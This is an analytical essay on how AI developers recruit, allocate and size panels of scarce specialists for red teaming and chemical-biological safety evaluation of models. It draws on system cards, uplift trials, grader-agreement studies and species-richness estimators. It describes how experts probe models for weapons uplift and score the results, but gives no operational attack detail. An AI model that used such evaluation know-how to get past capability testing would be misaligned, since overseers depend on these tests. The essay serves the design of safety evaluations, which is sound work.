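# Recruiting and retaining scarce specialists for AI red teaming and safety evaluation

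## What specialists do in model testing and why they are hard to get

AI red teaming means probing an AI model for harmful abilities or failures of its safeguards, usually before the developer releases it. It is part of safety evaluation, which also includes written tests, experiments with human participants and outside assessments. Much of this work needs no rare knowledge. Software can put thousands of questions to a model and mark the answers, and a contractor with a little training can check whether the model refuses plainly harmful requests. A smaller part needs virologists, chemists who have worked on defence against chemical weapons, or penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission. These people are specialists in the strict sense that their knowledge of a narrow field is too rare for an evaluator to replace them easily.

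In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concluded that its new Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross a threshold it calls CB-2. It gave its reasons in a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a model to report its safety tests. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise that now limits the development of novel chemical and biological weapons, so that a well-funded team would no longer have to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". This is hard to test because the testers need someone who knows what such a specialist would have answered, and few people do.

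Automated tests reveal less about this than their scores suggest. On a virology test that includes images, experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Anthropic still regards such tests as necessary but not sufficient, and its reasons for ruling out CB-2 came largely from people who had worked with the model. They found that it seldom produced a new idea and that its plans stayed too optimistic until a user objected. It also sometimes misreported the conclusions of genuine papers, which only a reader who knows the literature would notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, reports a similar complaint from chemists. That model presented made-up numbers as confidently as numbers it had found in a source, so the chemists had to redo the calculations to tell them apart. Anthropic also could not check by experiment, before launch,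 whether the model's biological designs would work.

### Four jobs for people in a test

In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. More than a dozen experts tested Claude Mythos Preview this way, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which went to a limited set of partners in April. The panel included virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers, and two experts in defence against chemical weapons covered the chemistry. Each expert worked through an attack scenario with the model, then scored the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3 and the uplift, meaning the help that the model added, from 0 to 4. An uplift score of 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 3 meant help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant rare insight that few experts could supply.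 The median uplift score was 2. Two biologists gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4.

Several panel members had noticed that the model helped most where the user knew least. One of the experts warned that this may be partly an illusion, because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. That difficulty explains much of why evaluators want specialists.

A human baseline is the score or time that people achieve on a test, which evaluators compare with a model's result. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has given 57 people the same task in modelling and designing RNA sequences, all from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic has compared three successive Mythos models with those 57 people, so a baseline can be reused as long as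 the task stays unpublished. Outside evaluators also use human baselines. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an OpenAI model, compares the model's scores with those of PhD-level experts, and SecureBio's own scientists also assessed the model by hand.

An uplift trial is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence to write a complete laboratory protocol in virology within 16 hours. Six had only the internet, ten had the older model Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders then looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below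 1.8 notable. Biologists who could write the marking scheme for such a trial are much rarer than biologists with a doctorate.

In June, Anthropic ran a smaller chemistry trial in which seven PhD chemists used the model and three used only the internet. It reported significant uplift over the internet-only group. Because that group had only three people, one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the result substantially.

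Specialists also grade what other people or models have produced. In another June exercise, six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three teams included specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading in the exact subject, and the other three had general microbiologists. Independent experts, whose number Anthropic does not state, ranked two of the three generalist teams above all the specialist teams. They estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five biologists in September, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but the graders could not reliably tell whose plan was whose. With only five or six teams in each round, neither ranking is strong evidence. The graders' difficulty in telling the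 plans apart is more interesting, because it suggests that an evaluator might need specialists only as judges and not as participants.

### How many experts stood behind the Mythos 5.1 decision

Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but they thought this conclusion relied too heavily on slow, subjective judgements from a few experts. Perhaps fewer than ten experts took part in the red teaming, with only three on chemical weapons. The reviewers urged the company to enlist more experts and to let an outside assessor examine the unpublished data.

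The figure for chemistry is right, since Anthropic reports the views of three chemistry experts. The figure for the whole panel is only a reasonable guess, because Anthropic shows the biologists as dots on a chart and never states how many took part. The panel figure also cannot include every specialist who contributed to the decision. The three chemists, the five biologists in the crop-disease exercise and at least two biology red teamers make at least ten people, unless someone did two jobs, and that count excludes the independent graders.

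Whether one specialist agrees to take part can change a test's result. Two of the three chemists rated Mythos 5.1 level with a knowledgeable expert, which is a 3 on the uplift scale. The third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. The median was 3, but if one of the two chemists who gave it a 3 had been unavailable, it would have been 1.5. That would have put the chemistry result below the median of 2 that Anthropic had treated in April as the minimum for a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability. CB-1 is the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds and concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons.

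The company also said in April that it would count scores of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign of CB-2. The two chemists it had at the time could not have met that minimum on their own, even if both had given a 4.

In Anthropic's defence, a missing rater would have had to see something very different to change the conclusion. Red teamers made much the same criticisms in April, June and September, that the models had too few new ideas and too much confidence, and according to Anthropic no expert has yet scored a model at the level of a world-leading expert. But some of the biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 had also tested Mythos 5, so some of the agreement between rounds comes from the same people giving the same opinion twice.

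Anthropic has since released a successor, and at least one exercise appears to have had more participants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the new system card in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another called the task impossible within 16 hours without the model. His objection is about what result would have triggered the threshold, a question that recruiting more people does not answer.

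### Why there are so few to ask

Few specialists are available for three reasons: few people have the skill, those who do can use their time profitably elsewhere, and some who are interested are not free to take part or become unwilling once they learn what the work involves. An evaluator who confuses these reasons is likely to spend money addressing the wrong one.

OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, a job advertisement, illustrates how narrow the skill is. The company wants someone with at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks who can also think like an attacker, has run programmes, and can explain a finding to lawyers and executives. Many scientists would meet one of these requirements. The post is permanent and carries responsibility for a whole programme, so a guest on a testing panel could presumably qualify with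 less, but would still need the scientific depth.

How many people is that? A related estimate is how many people in the world could cause a pandemic, excluding those who work for a state in an official capacity. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, part of the research organisation RAND, has published forecasting questions that provide inputs to that estimate but no headcount. One question is how many people will earn American research doctorates in microbiology and immunology between 2026 and 2030. The initiative also notes that the number of new virology PhDs per year has risen since 2021, according to National Science Foundation figures.

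None of this shows how many people a red team could recruit. Counts of new doctorates measure how many people enter a field each year, and a new graduate is years away from the experience that OpenAI wants. Microbiology and immunology together also cover far more than the virology that matters here. Excluding state employees makes sense for RAND's purpose, but scientists in government defence laboratories are among the first people a red team would want to invite. To get a number, a developer would have to list the people who have published on or worked on the exact problem.

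AI developers are competing for the time of largely the same specialists. OpenAI offers up to $320,000 a year plus equity for the post, so even a few days of a qualified person's time are expensive. Requests also come often. Anthropic alone made four releases in about seven months, issuing system cards for Mythos models in April, June and September, followed by *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. OpenAI expects its new hire to find more outside experts and to invite known ones to its bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding biological risks in its models.

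Exclusion is the hardest of the three to measure because there is little record of the people it removes. A scientist at a government laboratory may need permission for outside work and may not get it. Someone with a security clearance may know why a model's answer is wrong but not be allowed to say so. Developers also screen applicants, and OpenAI runs background checks and looks for good judgement with sensitive biological information. The chemical scenarios in Anthropic's April red teaming had to exceed the worst known terrorist attacks, which the company put at more than 3,000 casualties, and the biological ones had to go well beyond COVID-19. Some experts will not want to spend two days imagining such scenarios, whatever the fee. In its account of the chemical and biological testing of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic does not say how many experts turned it down or why.

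A developer needs to know why specialists refuse, because the remedy depends on the reason. A higher fee can persuade a virologist whose consulting work pays well, but it won't help when an employer forbids the work or when a field has only one expert. A developer that doubles its fee after ten refusals without asking the reasons may end up paying twice as much to only the people who would have accepted anyway.

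### What survey research has to offer

Survey researchers have spent decades studying how to get busy people to take part, and their terms are useful here. A sampling frame is the list of eligible people from which researchers draw their invitations. The response rate is the share of people invited who complete the task. A prepaid incentive is money or a gift that comes with the invitation, which the recipient keeps whether or not they take part. A promised incentive is paid only when the work is complete. A marginal participant is someone whose decision changes between two levels of payment, such as a person who would refuse $200 but accept $500. Attrition is the loss of participants between rounds of work, as when a virologist who tested a red team's spring model doesn't reply to the invitation to test the autumn one.

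Selection bias is the error that arises when people who take part differ from those who don't in ways that affect the result. Suppose a developer invites 40 virologists, ten accept, and they give a model an average uplift score of 2. If the other thirty would have averaged 3, the average for all forty would be 2.75, and the panel has understated the danger by 0.75 points. If the other thirty would also have averaged 2, the panel's result is correct despite the same 25% response rate. A low response rate is therefore a warning sign but not proof that a result is wrong. The developer sees only the ten scores, so it can't tell which case applies. In AI testing, even the direction of the error is hard to guess. The experts whom a security office keeps away might have given lower scores because they are the hardest to impress, or higher ones because they are the quickest to notice what a model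 has revealed.

Much of the evidence on payment in later sections comes from surveys of physicians. They are a useful comparison for invitations because, like the specialists, they earn well, have little spare time, and often get requests for it from strangers. They are also numerous and easy to sample from licensing registers, so researchers can randomly assign some to receive a payment with the letter and others a promise of payment. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute a difference in response to the payment.

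A developer could run the same experiment on its own invitations, but it would probably invite too few people to get a clear result. It would need to invite about 356 people on each set of terms, or about 710 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic's April panel had a little over a dozen biology experts. Several developers could get closer to the required number by pooling their invitations over a few years, if they were willing to share the names of the people they invited.

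Recruiting physicians for a survey is most like recruiting red teamers at the invitation stage, and less like it after that. A questionnaire may take a doctor twenty minutes. It seldom involves a background check or a subject that an employer might forbid, and it does not require 16 hours of helping a model plan a massacre. Trials with physicians can show how to get an invitation read and accepted. They are weaker evidence on whether a specialist will stay for two days of such work, and weaker still on whether the same person will come back to test the next model.

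## Deciding which tasks need a specialist

A developer needs fewer specialists if it gives them only the work that nobody else can do. An evaluation involves at least six jobs: describing the threat, writing questions, probing the model, providing a human baseline, grading answers and settling disagreements between graders. One virologist could do all six, and in Anthropic's red teaming the experts who probed the model also scored it. But some of these jobs require much less specialized knowledge than others, and a biologist with an ordinary doctorate can do several of them once a specialist has written down what a good answer contains.

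### How Anthropic divided the work on Mythos Preview

In the two uplift trials that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, biologists without weapons expertise attempted the tasks. This saved specialists' time. It was also better experimental design, because Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could supply missing expertise, and it couldn't learn that from participants who already had the expertise.

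In one trial, people using Mythos Preview wrote protocols that averaged 4.3 critical failures. The task concerned a known virus and a published method, so someone who knew the method could list in advance what a correct protocol must contain. The marking scheme had 96 points, and a grader only has to mark each critical failure as present or absent. Anthropic doesn't say who did the marking. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols on its own, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as with human participants. Once a developer has a marking scheme, it can test a model many more times without recruiting more participants.

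In the other trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The task had no single correct answer, so several outside experts graded the plans independently. Anthropic had decided that a single plan would count as notable if the graders found that the model had substantially improved it and that it was credible to carry out, and if it stood out from plans made with earlier models. No plan met this standard. The graders found technical gaps even in the best plans, and in some cases the model had elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out the problem. A general biologist might well have approved a fluently written plan that rested on a bad premise.

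The result depended heavily on those graders. One plan could have decided it, so one mistaken grade could have too. Anthropic also does not describe an internet-only group for this trial, so the finding that the plans were in line with those from earlier models relied on the graders' judgement instead of a control group.

### Which jobs a less rare expert can take over

Describing the threat means deciding which steps stop a real attacker and what kind of help would get the attacker past them. This takes few hours but requires the rarest knowledge, and careful work later can't fix a mistake made at this stage. Anthropic intends to retire an automated test of whether models can design DNA that gets past the safety screening at synthesis companies, because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically. The scoring may reject valid approaches and pass designs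 that would never function, and adding graders would not fix that.

A specialist also has to write the questions and the answer key, but other people can do much of the checking. A general biologist can find ambiguous wording, and anyone with a search engine can check whether a question is already online. Questions that are already online can disrupt a study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few novice participants found test questions posted in full online, and that the researchers stopped collecting data on one benchmark early.

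Open-ended probing is the hardest task to give to non-specialists. In September Anthropic had STEM fellows try red teaming with much the same instructions as the experts. The fellows' plans were only marginally feasible, and they found they had to draw on their own subject knowledge to phrase questions that got useful information out of the model. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans. Probing by non-specialists is still worth doing because it shows what a non-specialist attacker would get, but it is a poor guide to the most the model can do.

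Specialists also have blind spots when they test AI systems. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports on ten experts who tested a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. All ten compared its answers with the papers, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. The others came across wrong citations by accident. A research assistant with a checklist would check citations better and for less money.

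Whether a baseline needs specialists depends on the comparison. The baseline for an uplift trial is a group of ordinary biologists with the internet, and the main difficulty is keeping conditions equal. In Anthropic's protocol trials, people using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than people using the newer Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete its 16 hours and the Opus 4.6 group had three, so the older model may not have been better.

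A developer does not always have to recruit the experts for an expert baseline. Hacking, unlike virology, has live competitions that already attract them. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in such competitions. In the hardest one, the model placed 25th of 368 active teams. The organisers had already written new problems, built the automatic marking and attracted hundreds of skilled opponents, so Palisade got three of the six jobs done for free.

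### Grading with a written guide

Grading usually takes the most hours, so a developer can save the most specialist time there. The best evidence on automated graders comes from medicine and other ordinary professional work, where the answers are not secret. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians who had not helped write the scoring guides marked a model's answers to 159 items, making 1,296 separate judgements. The automated grader agreed with their majority vote at a kappa of 0.86. When each physician was compared with a reference built from the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two differed, kappa averaged 0.81.

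Kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On whether the model had applied evidence properly, individual physicians' kappas ranged from only 0.48 to 0.69, so software that matches the majority vote on such items is matching a standard on which the physicians disagree. The physicians' result does not mean that the software grades better than a doctor, and the paper warns against that reading for the items about evidence.

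Raw percentages are less informative because they include agreement by chance. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports that an automated grader of cancer-care answers gave the same rating as human experts 80.1% of the time, on average. That may be good agreement, but the percentage alone is not enough to tell. If two graders each passed 90% of items, chance alone would make them agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 80% agreement would give a kappa of −0.11. The two graders would never have agreed that an item had failed, and failed items are the ones that matter in a trial that counts critical failures.

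The wording of the grading guide makes a large difference to agreement. In *RubricsTree* (2026), agreement with clinicians rose from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79 when a tree of yes/no items replaced a grader that scored each health answer as a whole. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement between people and automated graders rose by about 20 points when yes/no marks replaced a three-level scale. Some of that gain probably comes from chance, since random guesses match more often with two options than with three. Agreement also depends on what an item assesses. For advice on privacy and security, *HelpBench* (2026) reports a correlation between automated and human scores of 0.96 on factual criteria but 0.78 on how well the answer delivered the advice.

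When specialists check an automated grader, they should record their own marks before they see the grader's, rather than just say whether its marks look reasonable. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders rated 96% of the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable. Yet the automated scores correlated with the humans' own at only 0.54, and just 40% fell within ten percentage points of them. Independent human graders disagreed with one another almost as much, so the gap is not entirely a fault in the software. Their disagreement also means that "acceptable" covers a wide range of scores.

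Even perfect agreement only means that graders are applying the guide in the same way. In June, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, down from Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers, which often left out small steps that the guide rewards, and did not consider it a real loss of ability. An automated grader would have repeated this mistake on every answer, and someone had to read the answers to find it.

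A biologist who isn't a specialist, or software that specialists have checked, can grade most yes/no items. When two graders disagree, someone should first check whether they read the item the same way. If they didn't, the wording is at fault and an editor can fix it. If they did and they disagree about the science, the question should go to the person who knows the subject best.

### Whether experts can still judge the models

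This division of labour assumes that the specialist at the top can tell a good answer from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio, doubt that specialists will keep this ability. Their experiment, published in February 2026, compared novices who could use several language models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each and in only one condition. The tasks came from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

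Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5 times. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. They averaged 0.277 against 0.222 on a virology test and 0.413 against 0.310 on one about human pathogens, but scored lower on molecular biology, at 0.253 against 0.325. The best model on its own scored 0.492 on the molecular biology test, well above both groups. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues or models, so their scores reflect quick, unaided work.

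In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues write that the field is reaching a point where even experts "can no longer reliably evaluate LLM performance". Their experiment didn't test this, because the experts answered questions and didn't grade models. A virologist who gets 22% on a hard test may still recognise a wrong dose when a model proposes one, because checking a step is usually easier than coming up with it. The scores also depend on an answer key, which nobody could have trusted if evaluating the models' answers were impossible.

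The claim most weakens the case for expert baselines. Once several models score twice as high as the average expert, "better than an expert" no longer distinguishes a new model from the one before it. The claim also weakens the case for grading from general impression and for having one specialist write questions alone, since one person may struggle to find a question that they can answer and the model can't. It affects the case for using specialists to describe threats or probe models carefully much less. Test scores have no bearing on describing threats, and careful probing was still finding serious errors in much stronger models seven months after the experiment, when Anthropic's reviewers caught quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and dose figures that proved to be guesses.

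Those are the errors that the reviewers caught, and nobody knows how many they missed. When graders could not tell specialists' crop-disease plans from generalists', the plans may have been equally good, or the graders may have missed real differences. A developer could find out by planting known errors in some of the answers and counting how many the graders find, which would test Zhang and colleagues' claim directly. The developer can't save money by letting novices grade themselves, because in the experiment, novices who used models and said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time.

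Reworr and colleagues similarly remark that the pool of experts able to evaluate models' hacking shrinks as the models approach superhuman performance. They give no data for this, and their own test shows that it matters less in hacking, because competition entries can be scored by checking the answer, however clever the solution is. They needed expertise afterwards to reconstruct how GPT-5 had solved three of the problems, because they could not see its reasoning. In weapons biology, the equivalent check would require making the weapon, so evaluators have to rely on expert judgement for longer. The *Review of the CB risk determination* for Mythos 5.1 calls for new automated tests partly for that reason.

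### Dividing 200 specialist hours

Suppose a developer has 200 hours of specialists' time and 300 protocols to mark, each of which takes an hour. The specialists can't mark them all, so the developer gives 50 hours to writing a scoring guide, 90 to grading and 60 to open-ended probing. Two specialists independently mark the same 40 protocols, which takes 80 of the grading hours, and a third spends the other 10 settling their disagreements. General biologists or an automated grader then use the guide to mark all 300, and the developer compares their marks on the 40 with the specialists' settled marks.

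If the two specialists agree on whether a protocol passes in 32 of the 40 cases, their agreement rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. If the model has a dangerous ability that any one hour of probing has a 1% chance of revealing, sixty hours would find it with probability 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. The table compares this plan with giving all the hours to one job.

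| Use of the 200 hours | Scoring guide | Protocols double-graded | Margin of error on 80% agreement | Chance that probing finds the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 guide, 90 grading, 60 probing | Yes | 40 | ±12 points | 45% |
| All on the guide | Yes | 0 | Unknown | None |
| All on double-grading | No | 88 | ±8 points | None |
| All on probing | No | 0 | Unknown | 87% |

Using all the hours for double-grading looks like the worst option. It more than doubles the sample but narrows the margin by only four points, and the other 212 protocols go unmarked because nobody else has a guide to mark them with. If all the hours went into the guide instead, the developer would have a long document but wouldn't know whether two people would apply it the same way.

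Giving all the time to probing is easier to defend because it nearly doubles the chance of finding the hidden ability. A developer that worries more about rare, severe abilities than about average performance should move hours to probing. But if it moves all of them, it will learn almost nothing about the 300 protocols. The case for more probing is also much weaker when an ability is easier to find. If each hour had a 5% chance of revealing it, 60 hours would already find it about 95% of the time.

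Specialists should do some of the probing before they write the guide, so that it covers failures nobody had expected, and they should try a draft on a few protocols before they finish it. The probing figures assume that every hour is a fresh attempt, but a specialist who has spent two days with a model starts to repeat ideas. Six specialists sharing 60 hours will therefore probably find more failures than one specialist working all 60.

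## Estimating how many specialists to recruit

How many specialists a developer needs depends on what it needs them for. A red team looks for flaws, so the value of adding one more person depends on how likely they are to find something everyone else has missed. In a human baseline, each extra person narrows the margin of error around the average. A panel large enough for one purpose may be far too small for the other.

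### The chance that someone finds a flaw

Suppose each tester has a probability p of finding a particular flaw, and the testers work independently. One tester misses it with probability 1 − p, and n testers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that one tester finds the flaw | 3 testers | 5 testers | 10 testers | 20 testers |
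|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 49% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

If each tester independently has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, ten testers will find it about 89% of the time, but if each has a 5% chance, ten will find it only about 40% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding the flaw, a developer needs 11 testers in the first case and 45 in the second. Three testers, the number of chemistry experts whose views Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1, would miss even the easier flaw about half the time.

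Usability researchers, who look for design faults by watching people use a product, have relied on this formula for decades. According to *Usability testing* (2010), a review of the method, researchers in the 1990s held that four or five users would uncover 80 to 85% of an interface's problems. Spool and Schroeder then tested websites and found only 35% of the problems with the first five users. Some problems serious enough to stop a purchase appeared only with the 13th and 15th users. The formula gives a p of about 0.3 for the older rule and about 0.08 for the websites. Nobody knows p in advance for a new AI model, but it is probably low because the developer has usually dealt with the obvious flaws before the specialists arrive.

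*Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices* (Vandewalle, Caron and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why p is hard to estimate from test results. First, the data leave out flaws that nobody found, which makes the estimate too high. With ten testers, each flaw on the list was found by at least one of them, so the estimated average p can't be lower than 0.1, however hard the missing flaws are to find. Second, flaws differ in difficulty, so a formula that uses the average p predicts that testers will find more flaws than they do. If half of the flaws have a p of 0.35 and half have a p of 0.05, the average is 0.2 and the formula predicts that ten testers will find 89% of them. They would find about 69%, including nearly all of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones.

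The formula also assumes that testers fail independently of one another, which is doubtful when they share training and tools. Suppose half of the specialists in a field have a background that gives each of them a 40% chance of finding a certain flaw, and the other half have no chance. The average p is again 0.2. A team with five people from each half would have a 92% chance of finding the flaw. If the developer instead recruits ten people with the same background, without knowing which background matters, the chance is about 50%. Recruiting only five of them would give a 46% chance, so the other five add less than four percentage points.

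Usability tests offer some evidence that background matters. In *Usability Evaluation for Online Professional Search in the Dutch Archaeology Domain* (2021), ten archaeologists tested a search tool. New complaints had nearly stopped after the fifth user, but the ninth, the only one who worked in commercial excavation, raised two more. Of the 31 issues, 18 came from only one of the three groups of users (commercial, academic and government). That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because any issue raised by only one person necessarily comes from one group. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for diverse participants in AI testing on the ground that failures show up differently across demographic groups and contexts of use. For a panel of virologists, I expect differences in laboratory, employer and subfield to matter more.

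### What ten penetration testers found and missed

The most useful data on how much professional testers' findings overlap come from a Stanford-led computer security study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave ten professionals access to a university computer science network with about 8,000 hosts. Each worked for about ten hours and made between 3 and 13 valid findings. Together they found 49 unique valid vulnerabilities. Most testers found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two testers. Every tester found at least one critical vulnerability, so a single tester would have been enough to show that the network was insecure, but ten were not enough to find everything wrong with it.

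How many flaws did all ten miss? The study does not estimate this, but its published totals allow a rough calculation with a method from ecology. Ecologists who survey a forest also need to know how many species they haven't seen. If most species on their list turned up in only one trap, many more are probably still out there. If nearly every species turned up in several traps, the list is close to complete. The Chao2 estimator turns this reasoning into a number:

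minimum total = flaws found + (1 − 1/n) × (flaws found once)² ÷ (2 × flaws found twice)

The results for each person add up to 69 valid findings. Eight people found one of the two common flaws and six found the other, which accounts for 14 findings and leaves 55 for the other 47 flaws. If one or two people found each of those 47, 39 had one finder and 8 had two. The estimated minimum total is then 49 + 0.9 × 39² ÷ 16, or about 135 flaws. On that estimate, the ten testers found at most 36% of the flaws.

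Using the discovery formula with an average p would have given a much too optimistic estimate. The average tester found 14% of the 49 known flaws. With p = 0.14, the formula predicts that ten testers will find 78% of all flaws, which implies a total of only about 63.

*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) explains that the result is a lower bound. The formula is about right if all flaws are equally hard to find, but the true number of missed flaws tends to be larger when some are harder to find than others. The calculation also assumes that the testers are independent random draws from one pool and that each of them is equally likely to find a given flaw. These assumptions hold only roughly here, because the ten testers chose to take part and their results ranged from 3 to 13.

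The calculation also depends on recognising when two reports describe the same flaw. If two testers describe one flaw differently and it is listed twice, each entry appears to be a flaw that only one tester found, and the estimate rises. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) describes a similar problem in genetics, where sequencing errors can look like species that appear only once. The review covers counts of individuals, not lists of who found what, but it found that simple methods based on single sightings tend to underestimate the total when the sample is small and the population varied.

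The weakest assumption is that no more than two people found any of the other 47 flaws. Lin and colleagues report this for most of them, but the titles in their list of findings suggest that two had three finders each. If so, 41 flaws had one finder and 4 had two, and the estimate rises to about 238. So 135 is the lowest estimate that fits the totals. It is safe to conclude that the testers missed more flaws than they found, but there is too little data to estimate how many more.

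Chao, Colwell and colleagues (2009), in *Sufficient sampling for asymptotic minimum species richness estimators*, estimate the chance that the next finding is new by dividing the number of flaws found only once by the total number of findings. Here that chance is 39 ÷ 69, or 57%, so an eleventh tester would probably add nearly four new flaws. By their method, finding half of the estimated 135 flaws would take six more testers, finding 80% would take 26 and finding 90% would take 42. Reaching 90% would therefore require more than four times the original effort again, compared with at most 1.1 times in the ecological surveys they examined. Forecasts that far beyond the original sample are unreliable, so the 42 is better read as a sign of how incomplete the list is than as a recruitment target.

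A developer has to stop recruiting before every problem has been found. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* proposes adding participants as long as the expected savings from catching more problems exceed the cost of including them. For a needle-free adrenaline injector, the first estimate, made after 20 participants, was that the manufacturer should test 100. In the network study, each tester received $2,000, so an eleventh would have cost a little over $500 per new flaw and a 37th about $1,700. Either price would be low for a flaw that let an intruder take over the network, but high for one that only revealed which version of a program was running.

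Keeping the same ten people for longer might have been cheaper than recruiting more. They submitted findings throughout their ten hours, and penetration tests usually last one to two weeks. But more time doesn't help if everyone's methods miss the same flaw. The researchers also ran an AI agent called ARTEMIS on the network, and two versions of it found a serious flaw on an old server that no person found, because the testers' web browsers refused to open the page. For people working that way, p was close to zero, and another ten like them would probably have missed it too. The Chao2 estimate can't count such flaws, since it covers only those that testers like these have some chance of finding.

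### When nobody finds anything

Red teamers may also finish without finding the ability they were looking for. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result should change the odds that a model is dangerous. Suppose ten independent testers each have a 20% chance of finding a dangerous ability if it exists, and never raise a false alarm. If all ten find nothing, the odds that the ability exists fall by a factor of about nine. If each tester has only a 1% chance, the odds fall by a factor of 1.1, so finding nothing is hardly any evidence that the ability is absent.

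One very good tester can be worth ten ordinary ones. In one of Kaur's examples, a red-teaming campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign would then lower the odds that the model is dangerous about ninefold. If a dangerous model gave a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts and an acceptable one half as often, a fixed test set would need roughly 4,400 prompts, with no harmful answers, to lower the odds as much. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real specialists.

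The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the two success rates. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failures would be weaker evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign. Similarly, a developer gains little from a specialist who gives nearly every model a high danger score, even if they never miss a dangerous one. Before enlarging a panel, the developer could have candidates test an older model whose abilities it already knows and see who can tell real help from plausible nonsense.

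### How many people a baseline needs

The usual measure of a baseline's precision is the standard error, which is roughly how much the average score would vary if the developer repeated the study with new people. It equals the standard deviation of individual scores divided by the square root of the number of people, so halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of biosecurity tests from SecureBio, shows how wide the margins can be. The team recruited biologists with a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology lab work and at least two years of Python experience. Each of the three tasks, called A, B and C here, had a five-hour limit and paid $200. The biologists spent a total of 175 hours on them. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published means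 and standard errors.

| Task | People | Mean score ± standard error | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean | People needed for a margin of ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.33 ± 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.07 to 0.59 | about 67 |
| B | 13 | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.37 | about 25 |
| C | 9 | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 0.27 | 0 to 0.41 | about 28 |

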